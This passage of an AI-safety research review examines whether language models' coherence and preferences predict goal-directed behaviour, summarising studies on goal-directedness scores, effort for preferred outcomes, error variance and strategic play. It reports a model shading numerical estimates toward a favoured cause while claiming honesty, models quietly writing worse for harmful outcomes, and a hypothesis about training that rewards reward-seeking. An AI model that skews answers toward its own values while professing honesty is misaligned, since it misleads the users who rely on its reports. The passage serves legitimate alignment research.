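Shah's and Thornley's main claims are about what the theorems prove, so the results in the table would undermine only their accompanying predictions, not those claims. Ngo makes no comparable prediction, and expects more progress from studying the concepts, instincts and desires behind a system's behavior than from talking about utilities.

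*Contra "Strong Coherence"* goes further than these critics and predicts that deep learning probably won't produce systems that maximize one fixed utility function. Its author expects deep learning systems to resemble people and other animals, whose values influence their decisions differently depending on context. One commenter disagrees and expects somebody to build a strongly coherent system anyway, perhaps with help from AI systems that aren't coherent themselves. Another expects AI agents to have goals and gradually resolve conflicts between the things they care about most, without becoming maximizers in every situation.

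This last prediction would be hard to tell apart from Omohundro's in everyday use, because both imply fewer contradictions on familiar tasks. They would differ in unusual situations, where the system has had little reason to resolve its conflicts and nobody has yet profited from them.

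## Do rationality scores predict goal-directed behaviour?

There is little evidence that rationality scores predict goal-directed behaviour. In experiments from 2026, models' preferences strongly predicted the advice they gave, but usually didn't make them work harder for outcomes they preferred. No study seems to have checked whether more coherent models are also more goal-directed after controlling for ability.

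A system can be goal-directed in pursuing a goal someone gives it or outcomes nobody asked for. Most existing measures cover only assigned goals.

### Separating effort from ability

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) measured whether a system behaves almost optimally for some goal. In small simulated worlds, they generated some policies (rules for what to do in each situation) that were nearly the best possible for a randomly chosen goal, and others that were random. A classifier then estimated the probability that a new policy came from each group. The score is the ratio of these probabilities, so a policy with an 80% chance of coming from the first group scores 0.8/0.2 = 4. A system that tries hard but lacks skill would score badly.

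Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

Goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The model can take any number of measurements, and averaging four halves the error. In a separate task, the model only has to estimate a block's height, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the first task.

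With four blocks, random towers average 15 cm and the best possible ones 17 cm. Suppose a model's measuring skill should let it build towers of 16.8 cm, but it builds towers of 16.2 cm. Its towers are 1.2 cm taller than the random average, when they should be 1.8 cm taller, so it scores 1.2/1.8 = 0.67.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at carrying out a plan, but did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan, which lowered its goal-directedness score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to measure a fairly stable trait.

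The method assumes that models do their best on the small tasks. If they don't, it underestimates their ability and overestimates their goal-directedness. The models date from early 2025 or before. They ran without reasoning mode because reasoning models often made up the environment's replies. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to finish quickly may appear less goal-directed when it is balancing two goals.

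Wrong actions can also come from wrong beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a target square in grids with walls. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the prompt). The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly.

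On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Scoring behavior alone would probably misclassify some of these false beliefs as a lack of effort. But a wrong move can also match the reconstructed grid by luck, especially on open grids, where two of the four directions are often equally good. In the densest mazes, only 37.4% of wrong moves matched. Editing the activations changed the model's moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so it isn't clear that the model uses the reconstructed grid to choose its moves.

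The model also moved toward objects irrelevant to its task. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. This looks more like a habit than a goal, and Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

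In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences motivate them. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or one cockroach. They then fitted utilities to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, so the models' preferences were highly consistent.

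Each model then entered an imaginary contest for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents or translations from Chinese. The prompt promised that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version, this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged pairs of texts without seeing the promise. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt:

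| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to try hard against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome had no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea helped in 25. A larger gap in utility didn't reliably help, and neither did reasoning mode for the essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing. The models could have written better texts for a preferred outcome, since those texts were no better than the ordinary ones that the plea had improved on.

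These results rule out a large effect on writing quality. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 comparisons ties, which the win rates exclude. If we count each tie as half a win, the upper end of the interval falls from 53.6% to about 52%.

The models may still have goals. Developers train them to write well whatever the text is for, just as a conscientious translator may work equally hard for every client while having strong views on who deserves the money. A model may also treat the sponsor's promise as fiction. The plea is an instruction, and models learn to follow instructions. It made the incident reports 66 words longer, for example, and the judges tended to favor longer texts. The plea's success therefore shows that the judges could detect a difference in quality, but not that a model's own preferences would produce one.

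It is harder to explain why models wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, since nobody had asked them to. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that training had probably taught models to avoid, and they removed outright refusals before judging, so the worse texts may be a milder form of refusal. In the main test, three of the four groups of outcomes involved saving lives, so even the less preferred outcomes were mostly good. The results would make sense if models hold back when an outcome is harmful but otherwise work at their usual level.

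Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that a model's preferences strongly predicted its advice. They measured how five leading models ranked 72 entities a user might donate to. In separate conversations, they asked each model which of two entities the user should choose. The rankings correlated with the advice at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

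The advice result is weaker evidence of motivation than it looks from the numbers, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question. The refusals are more interesting, since nobody asked the models to favor anyone. But training may make models wary of controversial organizations, which would both lower those organizations' rankings and increase refusals.

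Slama and colleagues also tested whether models' preferences affected their performance. They told the models that right answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required tools or hacking skills, preferences made no detectable difference.

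*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence that models act on their values. Models were asked to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and the prompt mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or bad cause depending on the answer. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate down to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while insisting it was being honest. Many other models also gave biased estimates, though some openly explained why.

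In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result. The difference may be because the transfer benefits the recipient directly, while an essay helps only if it wins a contest. Betley and colleagues don't claim that models pursue the same values in every situation, and many of the biases were small.

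Giraffe spots also show how acting on values can lower a rationality score. A model that shifts its estimates toward good outcomes becomes less accurate, and its probabilities can become inconsistent if the good outcome changes from one question to the next. So a model with goals of its own could do worse on some of these tests than one without.

### Random errors and consistent ones

A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore measured how much of models' error is consistent and how much is random:

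Error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 10, 12 and 14 on three attempts. Its average answer is 12, so its squared bias is 2² = 4. The answers differ from that average by 2, 0 and 2, so the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The total error is 4 + 2.67 = 6.67, and 40% of it is variance. Error-incoherence differs from the incoherence in earlier sections, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question has an error-incoherence of zero, even if that answer contradicts its answers to other questions.

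They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The variance share was higher on questions that took more reasoning, which also tended to be harder. Within the same question, it was higher for long attempts than for short ones, though the two groups were about equally accurate. But a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that unusually long reasoning is often a sign that a model is struggling rather than the cause of its errors.

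Model size had different effects on easy and hard questions. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on easy exam questions, but the share stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. A rising share doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic, as an example with invented numbers shows:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
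| Smaller | 40 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| Larger | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

The larger model has less bias and less variance. Variance makes up a larger share of its error only because bias fell faster. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern in small models trained to imitate an optimization program step by step.

Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI systems fail on complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Most of their tests can't establish this, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a high bias but isn't pursuing a wrong goal. They also believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing on their tasks. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that bias would dominate models' errors as the models become more capable.

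Variance also doesn't rule out a stable goal. A burglar who tries a different door every night is consistently trying to get in, but his behaviour looks unpredictable if we record only which door he picks. The variance share therefore depends on which outcome the tester measures.

Random variation also contributes to contradictions between conversations, so averaging several answers should improve both kinds of score. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth. For the larger model in the table, the variance would fall from 10 to 1 and the variance share from 50% to 9%, but the squared bias would still be 10. If that bias came from a wrong goal, the model would look much more consistent while pursuing the goal just as strongly.

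### From beliefs to actions

Accurate beliefs help a system pursue a goal only if it acts on them. Suppose a player can choose A, which earns 8 points if the opponent also plays A and 2 points otherwise, or B, which always earns 5. The player should choose A if the opponent is more than 50% likely to play A.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games of this type, a poker variant, and a word game with a hidden impostor. They used probes to read the models' beliefs from their activations. In the repeated games, the models could have played much better by acting on their beliefs about the opponent's strategy. Choosing the best reply to those beliefs would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play.

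One reason was that the models strongly tended to pick whichever action was labelled A. Shifting the activations toward a different belief about the opponent changed the models' play in the expected direction in only about 70% of the repeated games, compared with 50% by chance. Telling a model its own decoded beliefs changed its choices more, but didn't consistently earn it more points.

The models also got worse at updating their beliefs as the games went on. The correlation between their updates and those Bayes' rule required fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games, and by the third turn of the other two. In the repeated games, Llama's updates were about the right size early on and too small later. A short test of Bayesian updating would therefore overestimate how well these models update in a long negotiation.

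But the prompt for the repeated games required the models to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out calculations. The gap between beliefs and actions was also smaller in newer commercial models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

Models' stated preferences also carry over poorly to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' choices in standard one-off tests with their choices in strategic games. The models gave much more weight to the environment and to the other player's payoff in the one-off tests than in the games.

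An alternative is to infer a model's priorities from its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decisions, then estimate how bad the model must consider each kind of error to best explain those decisions. For instance, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20% acts as if missing a case were 4 times as bad as treating a healthy person. If a model's decisions imply a ratio of 4 in one batch of cases and 0.5 in the next, it isn't pursuing one consistent goal, even if its probabilities are coherent.

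### Confounding by capability

More capable models tend to have fewer cyclic preferences and can also carry out longer tasks, so coherence and goal-directed behaviour would rise together even if neither affected the other.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between capability and freedom from cycles on ordinary questions. Suppose capability also correlates at 0.9 with some measure of agency, such as success on long tasks. If capability is the only link between them, coherence and agency will correlate at about 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.60. A graph of the two would look like strong evidence that coherent models become agents.

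To find out whether anything is left over, a researcher can calculate a partial correlation, which removes the part that capability explains:

Partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here, r is the correlation between coherence and agency, and a and b are their correlations with capability. The partial correlation is about zero if r is 0.60 and about 0.30 if r is 0.70. With 20 models, the 95% interval for a partial correlation of 0.30 runs from about −0.18 to 0.66, so a result of that size could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 86 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if many of them were closely related models from the same developer.

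No published study seems to have made this calculation with a measure of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues remove the effect of ability from their goal-directedness score, but nobody seems to have compared that score with coherence for the same models. The studies by Zhou and Ackerman and by Slama and colleagues compare each model with itself, so differences in ability can't explain their results. But they test whether a model's preferences influence its behaviour, not whether more coherent models are more goal-directed.

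Zhou and Ackerman's results show that coherence isn't sufficient for this kind of motivation. Fitted utilities predicted between 93.4% and 95.6% of each model's choices, but none of the models reliably worked harder for the outcomes it preferred.

An experiment could avoid the problem by changing coherence directly. Researchers could train copies of one model to give more consistent preferences, check that their exam scores stay the same, and then repeat the block and writing tasks. Turning on reasoning mode would be a poor substitute because it usually improves ability as well as coherence.

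### Other predictors

The length of the tasks that models can complete is probably a better guide than rationality scores to how well they pursue a given goal, because a model that keeps losing track of the goal can't finish a task that takes a person a day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

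But task length depends on ability and reliability as well as goal-directedness. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model can fail on only about 0.7% of steps to succeed half the time. For 200 steps, the limit is about 0.35%. A model could therefore double the length of the tasks it can complete by halving its rate of random mistakes, without becoming more goal-directed. The trend also doesn't directly measure whether a model has goals that nobody gave it.

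The variety of a model's reinforcement learning may predict goal-directed behaviour better than its rationality scores do. With the same total computing power, more varied training could favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

If a developer trains a model on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them is rewarded in about 1% of the training, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all of it. If the developer uses only one kind of task, the trick can be rewarded just as often.

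This is only a hypothesis, but it concerns how a model could acquire a goal of its own, which neither coherence scores nor task lengths show. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model, using the same amount of computing power for each, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many, until both did equally well on coherence tests and long tasks. If the hypothesis is right, the broadly trained copy would be more likely to seek reward in a new environment, a difference that could not be predicted from the scores.
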